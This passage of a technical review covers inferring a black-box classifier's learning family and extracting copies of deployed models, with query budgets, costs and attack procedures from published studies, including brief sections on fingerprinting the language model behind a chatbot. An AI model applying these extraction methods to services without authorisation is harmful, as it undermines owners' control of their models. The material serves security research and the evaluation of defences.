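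The method cannot correctly identify a target whose family is not on its list, which limits its overall accuracy. If half of all deployed classifiers belong to unlisted families, a method that is right about 50.5% of the rest is right about only a quarter of all classifiers. It also gives the attacker no warning when it is wrong. Low agreement with every surrogate can mean that the target's family is unlisted, but it can also mean that the target is a nearest-neighbour model, which is hard to copy from random inputs. Building a proper "none of these" answer would require leaving whole families out of the metamodel's training and checking whether it can flag them.

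The experiment also makes every family equally common, but real services use some families more than others. Of the 31 times the metamodel returned "naive Bayes", 13 were correct and 18 were wrong. If naive Bayes were a tenth as common and the other families stayed the same, the expected number of correct answers would fall to 1.3 while the 18 wrong ones remained, so the answer "naive Bayes" would be right about 7% of the time. An attacker should therefore combine the metamodel's votes with a realistic estimate of how often lenders use each family, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

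### Models that belong to several families

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have made the list less adequate. These are large neural networks that a developer trains once, often on millions of artificial tables. The lender gives the model its table of past loans and a new application, and the model returns a prediction without further training.

TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks methods for tabular data on 51 datasets. Prior Labs reported that in September 2026 every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an AutoML system, which is software that tunes and combines many models automatically. None of the 11 families appears there as a single model. An AutoML system may average boosted trees, neural networks and nearest neighbours into one score, in which case it has no single correct family.

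A high benchmark rank doesn't mean that lenders have switched to these models. Even Prior Labs, which sells them, reports less one-sided results on harder data. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still came first on very large tables and on tables where the model must predict later cases from earlier ones, as lenders do. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles.

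Even so, these models are hard to place. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, whose last step is a form of nearest neighbours. Leaving out the averaging over several parallel copies of this step, the scores are

$$p(x)=\sum_n \alpha_n(x)\,y_n,$$

where $y_n$ marks the class of the $n$-th training row and the weights $\alpha_n(x)$ are positive and sum to one. In an ordinary nearest-neighbour model, $\alpha_n$ is $1/K$ for the $K$ closest rows and zero for the others. In TabPFN-3 every row gets some weight, and the weight depends on a notion of similarity that the network learned in training. The model also averages the predictions of several versions of itself, each of which sees the features transformed in a different way. "Neural network", "nearest neighbours" and "ensemble" would all be defensible answers.

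Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, would probably make some of the signature tests unreliable as well. It represents each value partly by its rank among the training rows and clips standardised values at 100 standard deviations from the mean. Once an applicant's declared income exceeds both the highest income in the training data and the clipping limit, raising it further should leave the score unchanged. Trees behave the same way, and radial SVMs approach this behaviour.

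Operators can also convert a model into another kind before deploying it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a tool that turns the foundation model into a compact neural network or a tree ensemble, which answers much faster and keeps most of the accuracy. *TabDistill* (2025) presents a separate method that uses TabPFN's internal representation of a small training set to produce a small neural network. If a lender deploys the tree version, "tree ensemble" is the right answer for an attacker, because the attack has to work on the deployed program, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the lender arrived at the model.

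An attacker could easily add a foundation model to the list as a twelfth family, since it needs only the few hundred labelled queries and no tuning. But a model that learns well from small tables would probably be the closest surrogate to most targets, as the radial SVM and logistic regression were in the 2025 experiment, so the closest-surrogate rule would return "foundation model" far too often. A metamodel could still use the extra agreement value if its practice targets included foundation models and the smaller models that operators derive from them.

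## What can be learned by training on the answers of many known models?

The surrogate method condenses the target model's answers into a few agreement values before the metamodel uses them. An attacker can also skip the surrogates and train a metamodel on raw answers. For this the attacker collects many models whose properties are known, sends them all the same queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and trains the metamodel on pairs of the form

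$$\big[f(q_1),\dots,f(q_n)\big]\ \longrightarrow\ \text{property of } f.$$

The target then gets the same queries, and the metamodel predicts the target's property from its answers. With 100 queries to a service that returns scores for ten classes, each model's answers form a list of 1,000 numbers.

The practice models must accept the same inputs as the target. The 2025 tabular experiment could train its metamodel on some datasets and apply it to another because a kappa of 0.86 means much the same for a loan model as for a medical one. Raw answers can't be compared across tasks in this way, because a medical model can't classify a loan applicant. The attacker therefore needs practice models for the target's task, and data to train them on. Zhao and colleagues warn that such attacks work less well when the target's architecture differs a lot from those in the metamodel's training set. A difference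 in training data weakens the attacks at least as much.

### When the tester chooses the training data

Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity vs. Performance*, studied six commercial services that trained classifiers on customers' uploaded data. Two of them, Google's Prediction API and Automatic Business Modeler (ABM), picked the learning method automatically and didn't disclose it. The researchers wanted to know whether these two used different methods for different data.

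Yao and colleagues began with two artificial datasets, each with two features. In CIRCLE, the classes form a disc and a surrounding ring. In LINEAR, a straight line separates the classes, except for some noise. They trained a model for each dataset on each service, queried it on a 100 by 100 grid and plotted the predicted classes. On LINEAR, both Google's and ABM's boundaries were straight lines. On CIRCLE, Google's boundary was a circle and ABM's was a rectangle, so the researchers concluded that Google had probably used a kernel method there and ABM a tree.

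Pictures like these are persuasive but need 10,000 queries for two features, and an equally fine grid for the loan service's three features would need a million. For their other datasets, the researchers trained metamodels instead. They had already run millions of experiments on their 119 two-class datasets, using scikit-learn and three services that let the customer choose the method (Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO), and each experiment produced a model of known type. For each dataset, they trained a random forest to tell linear from nonlinear models, using the predicted labels and summary measures such as accuracy. They didn't try to identify the exact method, because the predictions of different methods overlapped too much.

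They kept a detector only if its F-score in validation was above 0.95. The F-score combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect. Detectors for 64 of the 119 datasets passed, and all 64 scored above 0.96 on held-out experiments. On the other 55 datasets, linear and nonlinear models performed too similarly to tell apart.

Applied to the two secretive services, the detectors gave these results:

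| Service | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39 of 64 | 25 of 64 |
| ABM | 44 of 64 | 20 of 64 |

The two services got the same verdict on 49 datasets. Their choices weren't always good. Simply training a logistic regression and a decision tree and keeping the better one beat Google on 43 of the 64 datasets and ABM on 48. In about half of those cases, the better one was not the type of model the service had chosen.

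According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression. On ten of the 64 datasets, however, the detectors labelled more than half of Amazon's configurations nonlinear, and its boundary on CIRCLE was curved. Yao and colleagues suspected a nonlinear kernel or an undisclosed second method. A simpler explanation is Amazon's default binning of numeric features, which Tramèr and colleagues had reported a year earlier. A point lies inside a circle when $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is small enough, and logistic regression on binned features can approximate this sum because each term depends on only one feature. If binning was the cause, the documentation was correct about the algorithm, and the detectors correctly identified the boundary as nonlinear.

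None of the three providers confirmed the findings, since they kept such details confidential. The detectors' scores don't confirm them either, because the researchers split the experiments at random. The held-out models therefore came from the same software as the training models, often with nearly the same settings, while Google's and ABM's software was not in the training set. The division into two groups was also rough, as it counted naive Bayes as linear although the Gaussian version would produce a closed curve on CIRCLE.

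The setting was much easier than an attack on a finished model. The testers chose the training data, so they could train practice models on exactly the same records and use only datasets on which the two groups differ. They also knew the correct answers, which the accuracy measures required. Someone who queries the loan service has none of these advantages. They have to work with a model trained on the lender's dataset, which may well resemble the 55 on which the detectors failed even with this information.

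### Recovering the details of a neural network

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* drops the tester's control over training but still assumes that the attacker has the target's dataset. Its methods are called KENNEN. The researchers trained 10,000 convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, varying the architecture, the training procedure and the portion of MNIST used. They discarded networks with less than 98% accuracy and added ensembles of the rest, which gave them 11,282 classifiers. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and tested it on 1,000 others.

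The simplest version sends the same 100 ordinary digit images every time, and a small neural network, the metamodel, predicts 12 properties from the answers. A second version also optimises the images, alternately adjusting their pixels and the metamodel to make the answers as informative as possible about the properties. The table gives the accuracy in percent for some properties and the average over all 12.

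| Property | Chance | Ordinary images, top label | Ordinary images, scores | Optimised images, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (keeps the largest value in each small patch) | 50.0 | 58.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Dropout (switches off random units in training) | 50.0 | 56.9 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Activation function, of four | 25.0 | 31.2 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Number of convolutional layers, of three | 33.3 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
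| Optimisation algorithm, of three | 33.3 | 36.1 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Batch size, of three | 33.3 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Portion of the data used, of seven | 14.3 | 30.7 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| **Average of all 12** | 34.9 | 39.5 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

With scores, the metamodel recovered even training details that leave no obvious mark on the finished network. With only the top label, it did barely better than guessing, because every network in the collection classifies at least 98% of digits correctly and so gives nearly the same labels to 100 ordinary images. Using the least likely label instead raised average accuracy to 54.4%, because training doesn't push networks toward the same least likely digit. A full ranking of the ten digits, without scores, gave 69.7%, close to the result with scores.

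Label-only access limits an attacker less when the attacker designs the query. In a third version, the researchers optimised a single image for each property so that the digit returned would reveal the property. For max pooling, they searched for an image that networks with pooling would classify as "1" and networks without it as "0". One query was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for 100 ordinary images. Average accuracy across the 12 properties was 52.7%.

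Such images look unnatural, so an operator might notice them. Optimising them also requires gradients from the practice models, which describe how each pixel affects the output. Trees and nearest-neighbour models don't provide useful gradients, so an attacker who wanted to tell learning families apart would have to find good queries another way. The version with fixed queries works for any kind of model.

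Adding queries stopped improving accuracy at about 500, but adding training models was still improving it when the researchers had used all 5,000. After training only on networks with two or three layers of each type, the metamodel kept 77% of its advantage over chance on networks with four of each, or 81% with optimised images. Unfamiliar training procedures reduced these figures to 64% and 70%. These losses are fairly mild, but every network in these tests was trained on MNIST.

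All the digit classifiers are neural networks, so this experiment concerns settings within a family. A smaller experiment, which comes closer to inferring the family itself, used 19 public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The task was to identify which of five types of architecture a network had (SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet or DenseNet). Accuracy was 90.4% with 100 ordinary photographs and 94.8% with 1,000, against 20% by chance.

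That figure isn't comparable with the much lower 50.5% for 11 families of tabular classifiers. The metamodel's training data always included close relatives of the network it was tested on, such as ResNets of other depths, and all 19 networks had learned the same task. With so few networks, the experiment also can't show how well the metamodel would do on a ResNet that someone else had trained on their own photographs.

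### When the attacker doesn't have the target's data

*DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a KENNEN metamodel works without the target's dataset. The test used photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, including dogs, horses and houses. A metamodel trained on the answers of cartoon classifiers was right about 80% of the time for other cartoon classifiers, but only about 40% of the time for classifiers trained on photographs or sketches, roughly what guessing would give.

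This is a serious problem for the approach, since operators rarely publish their training data. DREAM assumes that the attacker knows only the classes the target can return, which most services reveal. The attacker collects images of those classes in several styles and trains practice models on each style separately. A neural network then converts the models' answers into a new set of numbers, while opposing networks are trained to identify from those numbers which style each model learned from. Training continues until the opposing networks can't identify the style. The numbers should then reflect the model's construction rather than its data, and the metamodel learns from them.

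The researchers left out one dataset at a time and predicted nine properties of the models trained on it. They repeated this with four datasets of handwritten digits. For comparison, they trained an ordinary KENNEN metamodel on the pooled answers from the other datasets.

| Target's training data | Chance | KENNEN, pooled answers | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.8% | 47.5% | 52.4% |
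| Cartoons | 39.8% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Sketches | 39.8% | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| Digits, MNIST | 39.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Digits, EMNIST | 39.8% | 50.1% | 56.9% |
| Digits, DIDA | 39.8% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Digits, USPS | 39.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |

DREAM had the best average every time, but the averages were low. On the three picture styles it beat chance by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 40 for a metamodel that had the right data. The pooled KENNEN results show that about half of those 11 points come from training on more than one style. The change of data reduced accuracy much less for some properties than for others. DREAM detected batch normalisation in 91% of the EMNIST models and 73% of the sketch models, but its accuracy for the number of layers was mostly within ten points of chance.

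The 2024 version of *DREAM* adds harder tests. DREAM averaged 54.6% when the practice models were trained on sketches and cartoons but the targets were trained on CIFAR, a set of small photographs with many more classes. On vision transformers, a different type of image network, it reached 47.2%, compared with 27.9% by chance. The practice models in that test were also vision transformers, so the test doesn't show whether the method can tell a transformer from a convolutional network.

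Training the 13,000 networks for one collection took about 45 days on a single graphics processor. Adding practice models beyond the first 1,000 gave no steady improvement, unlike in the MNIST experiment. If the practice data are of the wrong kind, the metamodel presumably gets better at recognising patterns that the target doesn't share.

An attacker could adapt the idea to the loan service by training practice models on several invented or public sets of loan records with the same three features. This would take little computation because small tabular models train in seconds, but none of these studies tried it. The surrogate method works across datasets without this correction. That is a good reason to prefer it for tabular services, even though it has to train new surrogates for every target.

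### Which queries to send, and how many

If the target is an exact copy of a model the attacker already has, she doesn't need a metamodel. *FBI* describes a method of elimination. The attacker runs every known model on a stock of ordinary photographs and stores the answers. She then picks the photograph expected to rule out the most candidates, sends it to the black box and drops every model that answered differently. With 35 ImageNet models and their variants, 1,081 candidates in all, she never needed more than five photographs to find the original model behind the black box. If the service returned its five most likely classes, one photograph was enough in 90% of cases.

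Five answers can be enough because an ImageNet label distinguishes up to 1,000 classes and so carries up to ten bits, compared with one bit for a loan decision. But elimination requires exact matches, so if the target isn't one of the known models, it eventually rules out every candidate.

For modified models that aren't in the stock, *FBI* measures how strongly the black box's answers depend on those of each known model. The distance is

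$$D=1-\frac{I(Z,Y)}{\min\big(H(Z),H(Y)\big)},$$

where $Z$ and $Y$ are the two models' answers, $I$ is their mutual information (how much one reveals about the other) and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied a model's answers are. $D$ is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. If no known model is close enough, the investigator gives no answer, so the method has the "none of these" option that the surrogate method lacks. The photographs should be neither too easy, since all models then agree, nor so hard that even a slightly modified copy answers differently from its original.

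Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, explain why difficult inputs are useful. They studied how an owner can recognise a stolen copy of her model, and proposed a very simple test: find an input that her model gets wrong and see whether the suspect makes the same mistake. An exact copy always does. For an unrelated model, let $\delta$ be the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, and let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the accuracies of the owner's model and the suspect. The chance that one such query clears the suspect is at least

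$$\frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose both models are 80% accurate and disagree on 30% of inputs. A random input then clears the suspect 30% of the time, but an input that the owner's model gets wrong clears it at least 50% of the time.

On two existing benchmarks, this test did about as well as the best published methods, most of which compute special inputs near the decision boundary. Godinot and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. The unrelated models in these benchmarks are often trained on different data from the stolen model, which makes them easy to tell apart from it. Tests of metamodels may also be too easy when the metamodels learn from close relatives of the models they are tested on. Comparing them with an equally simple method would help to settle this.

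Shared mistakes are less useful for inferring a family because they identify an individual model. Two decision trees trained on different loan records will make different mistakes. The best queries for inferring a family are ones where decision trees tend to give similar answers whatever their training data, while other families give different answers.

*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* puts a number on how many queries are needed. Suppose that the classes of models differ in $r$ independent respects, and that a randomly chosen query has probability $\rho_\ell$ of revealing nothing about respect $\ell$. With $m$ queries and $n$ labelled models, the probability that even the best metamodel does no better than chance is at most

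$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m}+\gamma(n),$$

where $\gamma(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number of labelled models grows. The first term falls exponentially with the number of queries. If there is one respect and 70% of queries are useless, nine queries bring this term below 5%. If 95% are useless, as may be the case with ordinary loan applications, it takes 59.

"Better than chance" is a weak standard, since 51% accuracy would meet it. The paper also proves that the same rate holds for getting close to the lowest achievable error, if the numerical summary of each answer loses no information. That result helps only if the lowest achievable error is small, and it is 50% for two families that produce the same rules equally often.

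The second term matters at least as much. In one simulation, models could differ in ten respects, giving 1,024 possible combinations. With only 100 labelled models, most combinations never appeared in training, and the failure rate stayed near 50% however many queries the researchers allowed. More queries can't make up for too few labelled models. This result fits the pattern in the MNIST experiment and strengthens the case for more practice datasets in the tabular one.

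The researchers also used the labelled models' answers to estimate which queries are informative, and tried this on three auditing tasks with language models. The tasks were to detect whether a model's additional training had included questions about politics, to detect a hidden instruction that biased a model's advice, and to find systems with access to restricted documents. On the third task, ten selected queries and 80 labelled systems brought the error close to zero. In each task, all the systems were versions of a single base model with one deliberate difference, and they seemed to differ mostly in a single respect. Learning families probably differ in more ways, so the number of queries and labelled models needed to identify them is unknown.

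### Identifying the language model behind a service

Researchers increasingly study how to identify the language model behind a chatbot or a paid interface. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), LLMmap sends eight fixed prompts, and a trained model identifies the exact version from the replies. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes the prompts as including knowledge questions, safety-related requests and text in mixed languages. LLMmap applies KENNEN's fixed-query procedure to text.

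Very short answers can also be enough to identify a model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, and compares how often each answer comes up. Each answer is a single token (a word or part of one). One commercial service sold as a company's own flagship model gave answers with the same distribution as an open model from the Qwen series. *Forty Questions* (2026) likewise identifies models from one-word answers.

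Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives this as the reason methods that use only outputs are less reliable than those that can inspect the model. A tabular classifier normally returns the same answer to the same input, but "approve" or "refuse" contains far less information than a paragraph of text.

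The larger difference is that the investigator is looking for a particular model rather than a learning family. Many services run the same few dozen language models, and anyone can query most of these in advance and record their replies. Identifying one of them is therefore closer to *FBI*'s search among known models than to working out the family of a model that a lender trained privately. It also reveals little about the learning family, because practically all the candidates are transformers.

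## How much does knowing the family help in copying the model?

Knowing the family helps most when the attacker has an extraction method designed for that family. Such a method can recover the target exactly, sometimes with fewer queries than it takes to infer the family. Knowing the family helps less when the attacker trains a surrogate, because they can train several kinds on the same answers from the target and keep the one that agrees with it best.

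How much knowing the family helps also depends on what the attacker accepts as a copy. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, distinguishes a surrogate that agrees with the target on some distribution of queries from a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same answer as the target on every input.

### Solving for a logistic regression

The four-query attack on the loan service's logistic regression is a small example of a method that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2016. The method takes $d+1$ queries for a model with $d$ features and two classes. On their two-class datasets, it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the target on every test input.

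With $c$ classes, each class has its own weights and offset, so there are $c(d+1)$ unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues fitted them numerically, adjusting the copy until its scores matched the scores the target had returned. They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. All four copies below agreed with their targets on every input tested.

| Target | Training data | Queries | Time |
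|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the digit model cost seven cents to copy.

The digit images have 64 features, one per pixel, and ten classes. That makes $10\times65=650$ unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues used one query for each. In principle, 65 well-chosen queries are enough to determine the model if the scores are precise enough, because each answer gives the log-ratios of all ten scores.

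The 1,485 queries for the census model include a search for the edges of Amazon's bins. The attackers needed these edges before they could write any equations, and they reused the answers from the search in the equations.

When the target's model type is unknown, Tramèr and colleagues recommend the extract-and-test approach described earlier. They also used it to work out details of Amazon's preprocessing and to find the kernel width $\gamma$ of radial SVMs.

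### Following the paths of a tree

Equation solving does not work on decision trees, so the path-finding attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses each leaf's score to identify that leaf.

Suppose an applicant with an income of 50,000 lands in a leaf with a score of 0.7134. The attacker keeps debt and credit history fixed and tries the lowest and highest possible incomes. Wherever two incomes give different scores, the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between them to locate the threshold. This might show that the score stays at 0.7134 between 31,400 and 62,000. Doing the same for debt and credit history gives the full box of inputs that reach this leaf, and inputs just outside the box lead to leaves the attacker has not visited yet. The attack ends when no new leaves remain.

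Two leaves with the same class and score look like one leaf, which can hide a threshold. The steak model has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of class and score, and path finding with complete queries gave a copy that agreed with it on only 86% of random inputs. Incomplete queries let the attackers rebuild the tree from the root down, which produced the perfect copy in the table. The number of queries needed rises quickly with the size of the tree, and a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax records, took 29,609.

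*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an exact attack that needs far fewer queries but requires the service to return counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would have received a different decision ("approved if your debt were 2,000 lower"). The attacker starts with a box that covers the whole input space and asks for the counterfactual nearest to the box's centre. Each feature that differs between the two points reveals a threshold, so the attacker cuts the box there and repeats the process on the pieces. A piece with no counterfactual inside it lies entirely in one class.

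The attack works on single trees, random forests and boosted trees because all of them have axis-aligned boundaries. The attacker needs to know that the boundaries are axis-aligned, but not which of the three methods produced them. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 100 trees exactly with 130 queries on average.

That figure is probably not typical, because COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes/no, so even a large forest cannot cut the space into many distinct boxes. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature, which can reach millions for continuous features. The service must also restrict its search to whatever box the attacker names. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of extraction from tabular classifiers, reports that deployed services rarely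 do this.

### What labels alone cost

Without scores, copying takes far more queries. Tramèr and colleagues measured both cases, and these are their averages over several datasets:

| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, exact | 827 for over 99% agreement; 2,050 for a nearly exact copy |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 queries, exact | 26,000 for over 99.9% |
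| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries for over 99.9% | 108,200 for about 99% |
| Radial SVM | Not tested | 2,050 for over 99% |

The 2,050 queries in the first row are for Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack, which finds points on the decision boundary by repeated halving. Each point takes a dozen or more queries to find and gives one equation, $w\cdot x+b\approx0$, whereas every query that returns a score gives one. The other label-only results come from retraining, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on the model's answers. In the best version for linear models and SVMs, the attacker then sends new queries close to the surrogate's boundary and trains again. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try decision trees with labels only, and expected retraining to work badly on them.

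Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) improved on several of these results in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. (Ma and colleagues cite this work under its 2020 publication date.) In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. An attacker with a limited number of queries must make the same choice, so any active learning algorithm that can invent its own examples is also an extraction attack.

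For a linear rule, the algorithm keeps track of all the weight vectors that fit the labels so far and constructs the query that should shrink this set fastest. It copied a two-class rule with 64 features from 900 labels, with an error of at most 0.0001 in a weight vector of length 1. No method could use far fewer labels, because specifying such a vector to that precision takes about 840 bits and each label provides at most one bit.

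For a radial SVM, the attacker generates random candidates, queries the one closest to the current copy's boundary and retrains. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that this was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the retraining by Tramèr and colleagues. For trees, the attacker compares the current tree with the best alternative that labels a candidate input differently. If the two fit the earlier answers almost equally well, the attacker sends the query; otherwise they usually skip it. This was about as efficient as earlier attacks on trees, without using scores.

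The formal definition of extraction in that paper assumes the attacker knows the family from the start, but much of the procedure would work without that knowledge. Querying where the current copy is least certain makes sense for almost any surrogate, and only the training step is specific to SVMs or trees.

### When inferring the family costs more than copying the model

To infer the family, the surrogate method in *Cracking black-box models* uses 200 queries per feature, or 12,800 for the digit data. Copying the logistic regression trained on those data took 650 queries.

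| Target | Access | Features | Queries to copy it | Queries to infer its family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression, ten classes | Scores | 64 | 650 | 12,800 |
| Digits, linear rule, two classes | Labels | 64 | 900 | 12,800 |
| German credit, tree with 26 leaves | Scores | 11 | 1,150 | 2,200 |
| Steak survey, tree with 193 leaves | Scores | 12 | 4,013 | 2,400 |
| Tax records, tree with 318 leaves | Scores | 31 | 29,609 | 6,200 |
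| Digits, logistic regression, ten classes | Labels | 64 | 65,000 | 12,800 |

When a linear model returns scores, inferring its family before copying it makes no sense. With two classes, inferring the family takes 200 queries per feature and gives the wrong answer about half the time, while copying the model by solving equations takes about one query per feature. If the solution also predicts the scores of a few extra queries, the attacker has shown that the model is linear, at least where they tested it, and already has the copy.

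The attempt is worthwhile even when the target is unlikely to be linear. Suppose an attacker with 64 features and two classes spends 65 queries on solving the equations and ten on checking them. Failure costs 75 queries, and success saves the 12,800 that inference would have cost. Trying the equations first therefore pays off if the chance of a linear model is above

$$\frac{75}{12{,}800}\approx0.6\%.$$

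Even in the lower rows of the table, where copying the model takes several times as many queries, knowing the family saves queries only if the attacker would otherwise have wasted them on the wrong attack. An attacker who tries path finding on a logistic regression needs only a dozen queries to see that there are no leaves to find, because every new income gives a new score, however narrow the interval. An attacker who has collected labels for 65,000 random inputs to train a linear surrogate can reuse them to train a forest.

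Inferring the family first saves a lot of effort only when an attack designed for the wrong family is resource-intensive, fails late, and collects answers that the next attack can't reuse. Few published attacks meet all three conditions, although those that adapt their queries to the surrogate come close.

### Whether the surrogate has to match

According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, a surrogate's architecture doesn't have to match the target's. The experimental results on this point conflict less than they first seem to.

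Tramèr and colleagues made two copies of a softmax regression that had 530 unknown parameters and was trained on census records. The first copy, also a softmax regression, needed 530 queries and gave the same label as the target on every test input. The second, a neural network with 1,000 hidden units, used ten times as many queries and agreed with the target on 99.5% of test inputs. Either copy would probably satisfy someone who wants free predictions. The attacker could have got the more accurate copy without knowing the family in advance, by trying a softmax model first and keeping it if it fitted.

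Khouna and colleagues ran a larger comparison on tabular data. They trained surrogates on the answers and counterfactuals of decision trees and random forests, and varied what the attacker knew. One surrogate came from the target's family with default settings, a second came from the same family with the target's exact settings, and a third, for an attacker who knew neither, was a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The network always did worse than the other two. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundaries, which are axis-aligned in the target and the same-family surrogates but not in the network.

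Knowing the target's exact settings didn't help, and sometimes slowed the copy's progress by limiting its depth. For tree-based targets, the family therefore seems to be the right level of detail for an attacker to infer. The evidence that the surrogate's family has to match the target's is narrower, because all the targets were tree-based and the only mismatched surrogate was a small network. A boosted tree or a radial SVM might have done better.

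The 2025 experiment by Fabra-Boluda and colleagues is a tougher test, although they ran it for another purpose. With labels, the matched surrogate was the closest of the 11 for only 84 of the 275 targets.

These results are mostly errors for family inference, but an attacker who only wants a copy can ignore the family. The surrogate that agreed best with the target was the best copy available on those test inputs. An attacker who knew the right family and used it would have got a worse or equal copy about 70% of the time.

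A matched surrogate beats a small, untuned neural network, but a method that learns well from a few hundred random labels often beats the matched surrogate. An attacker can cover both cases by training several kinds of surrogate and keeping the best. With 1,000 held-back answers, the standard error on a fidelity of 95% is 0.7 percentage points, so surrogates that are hard to rank are nearly equally good, and picking the wrong one matters little.

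An attacker can often narrow down the possible families before training anything. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) considers services that explain each decision. An attacker who sees rule-like explanations can infer that the model consists of logical rules, so the experiments use single trees, random forests and boosted trees as surrogates, without requiring the attacker to determine which of the three is correct.

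A copy that agrees with the original model on test inputs may disagree with it elsewhere. For example, a ReLU network that matches the lender's tree on ordinary applications may still reverse its decision at an income of 10 million, where the tree's answer no longer changes. The test inputs therefore have to resemble the inputs on which the attacker plans to use the copy.

### How much a matched surrogate achieves by itself

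Magara and colleagues always gave their attacker the right family. They assumed, as in an earlier attack, that the attacker could identify the family while training surrogates. They compared ways of choosing the queries by attacking five families on six tabular datasets, with a budget of 1,000 queries (100 for the smallest dataset).

The basic method starts from a few real examples and changes randomly chosen features in small steps. The proposed attack, CUTPURSE, also generates more varied inputs, runs a binary search between inputs with different labels, and places queries around each feature's quartiles, which the attacker estimates from their own data. The table gives the average fidelity over the six datasets.

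| Target and surrogate | Basic queries | CUTPURSE | Range with CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.7% | 86.8% | 78.0–97.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6% | 83.2% | 75.4–89.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.1% | 72.3% | 63.1–86.7% |
| Decision tree | 59.7% | 75.0% | 49.6–89.9% |
| Random forest | 72.0% | 83.2% | 73.4–91.3% |

With the same family and budget, the choice of queries changed fidelity by 5 to 15 percentage points on average. On one crop dataset, better queries raised the fidelity of the logistic regression copy from 38.9% to 91.6%, so a surrogate from the matching family can still be a very poor copy if its queries are badly chosen.

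Even 91.6% is low for a logistic regression. The crop data have seven features, and the service in this experiment returned scores, so an attacker could in principle have copied the model exactly with eight queries and some algebra. CUTPURSE used up to 1,000 queries because it trains every surrogate on labels, whatever the family. Knowing the family therefore helps much more when the attacker exploits the linear rule than when they only use it to choose a surrogate.

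Magara and colleagues did not train any mismatched surrogates, so their results can't show how much fidelity the match contributed.

### Whether some families are harder to copy

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a preprint from July 2026, reports a large gap between linear models and random forests. The attacker saw only labels and could send up to 10,000 queries, chosen either at random or adaptively from a pool of real data. Adaptive querying picks the inputs the surrogate is least certain about. With it, the attacker copied a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits with 96.22% fidelity and a linear SVM with 93.84%.

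On news articles, the better strategy depended on the target:

| Target, news articles, 10,000 queries | Random queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93.72% | 95.07% |
| Random forest | 73.39% | 52.34% |

The preprint attributes the forest's result to its jagged boundary. The surrogate is uncertain at many small corners, and an attacker who concentrates queries there learns little about the rest of the space. The preprint therefore recommends forests to operators worried about copying.

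That recommendation goes further than the evidence. The experiments used only images and text, with three random seeds, and the method section does not specify the surrogate's family. On the tabular data of Magara and colleagues, forests were only 3.6 points harder to copy than logistic regressions. Searching near the boundary also helped with forests on that data, adding 4.7 points on average in an earlier version of their attack. If a service returns counterfactuals, an attacker may be able to copy an entire forest in 130 queries.

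The news result shows a case in which knowing the family could save queries. Adaptive querying gained about one point on the linear model and lost 21 on the forest, and an attacker who picked the wrong strategy might notice only after using most of the query budget. A short trial isn't a safe way to choose, because it could lead the attacker to reject the better strategy. The preprint suggests that adaptive querying can be less effective at small budgets, and CUTPURSE sometimes trailed simpler methods at 100 queries but overtook them by 250.

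### Services that hide several models

Copying is harder when different models answer different queries. Suppose the lender sends half of all applications to a tree and half to a logistic regression. The four equations for the logistic regression then contain some of the tree's scores, and a surrogate trained on the mixture copies neither model well.

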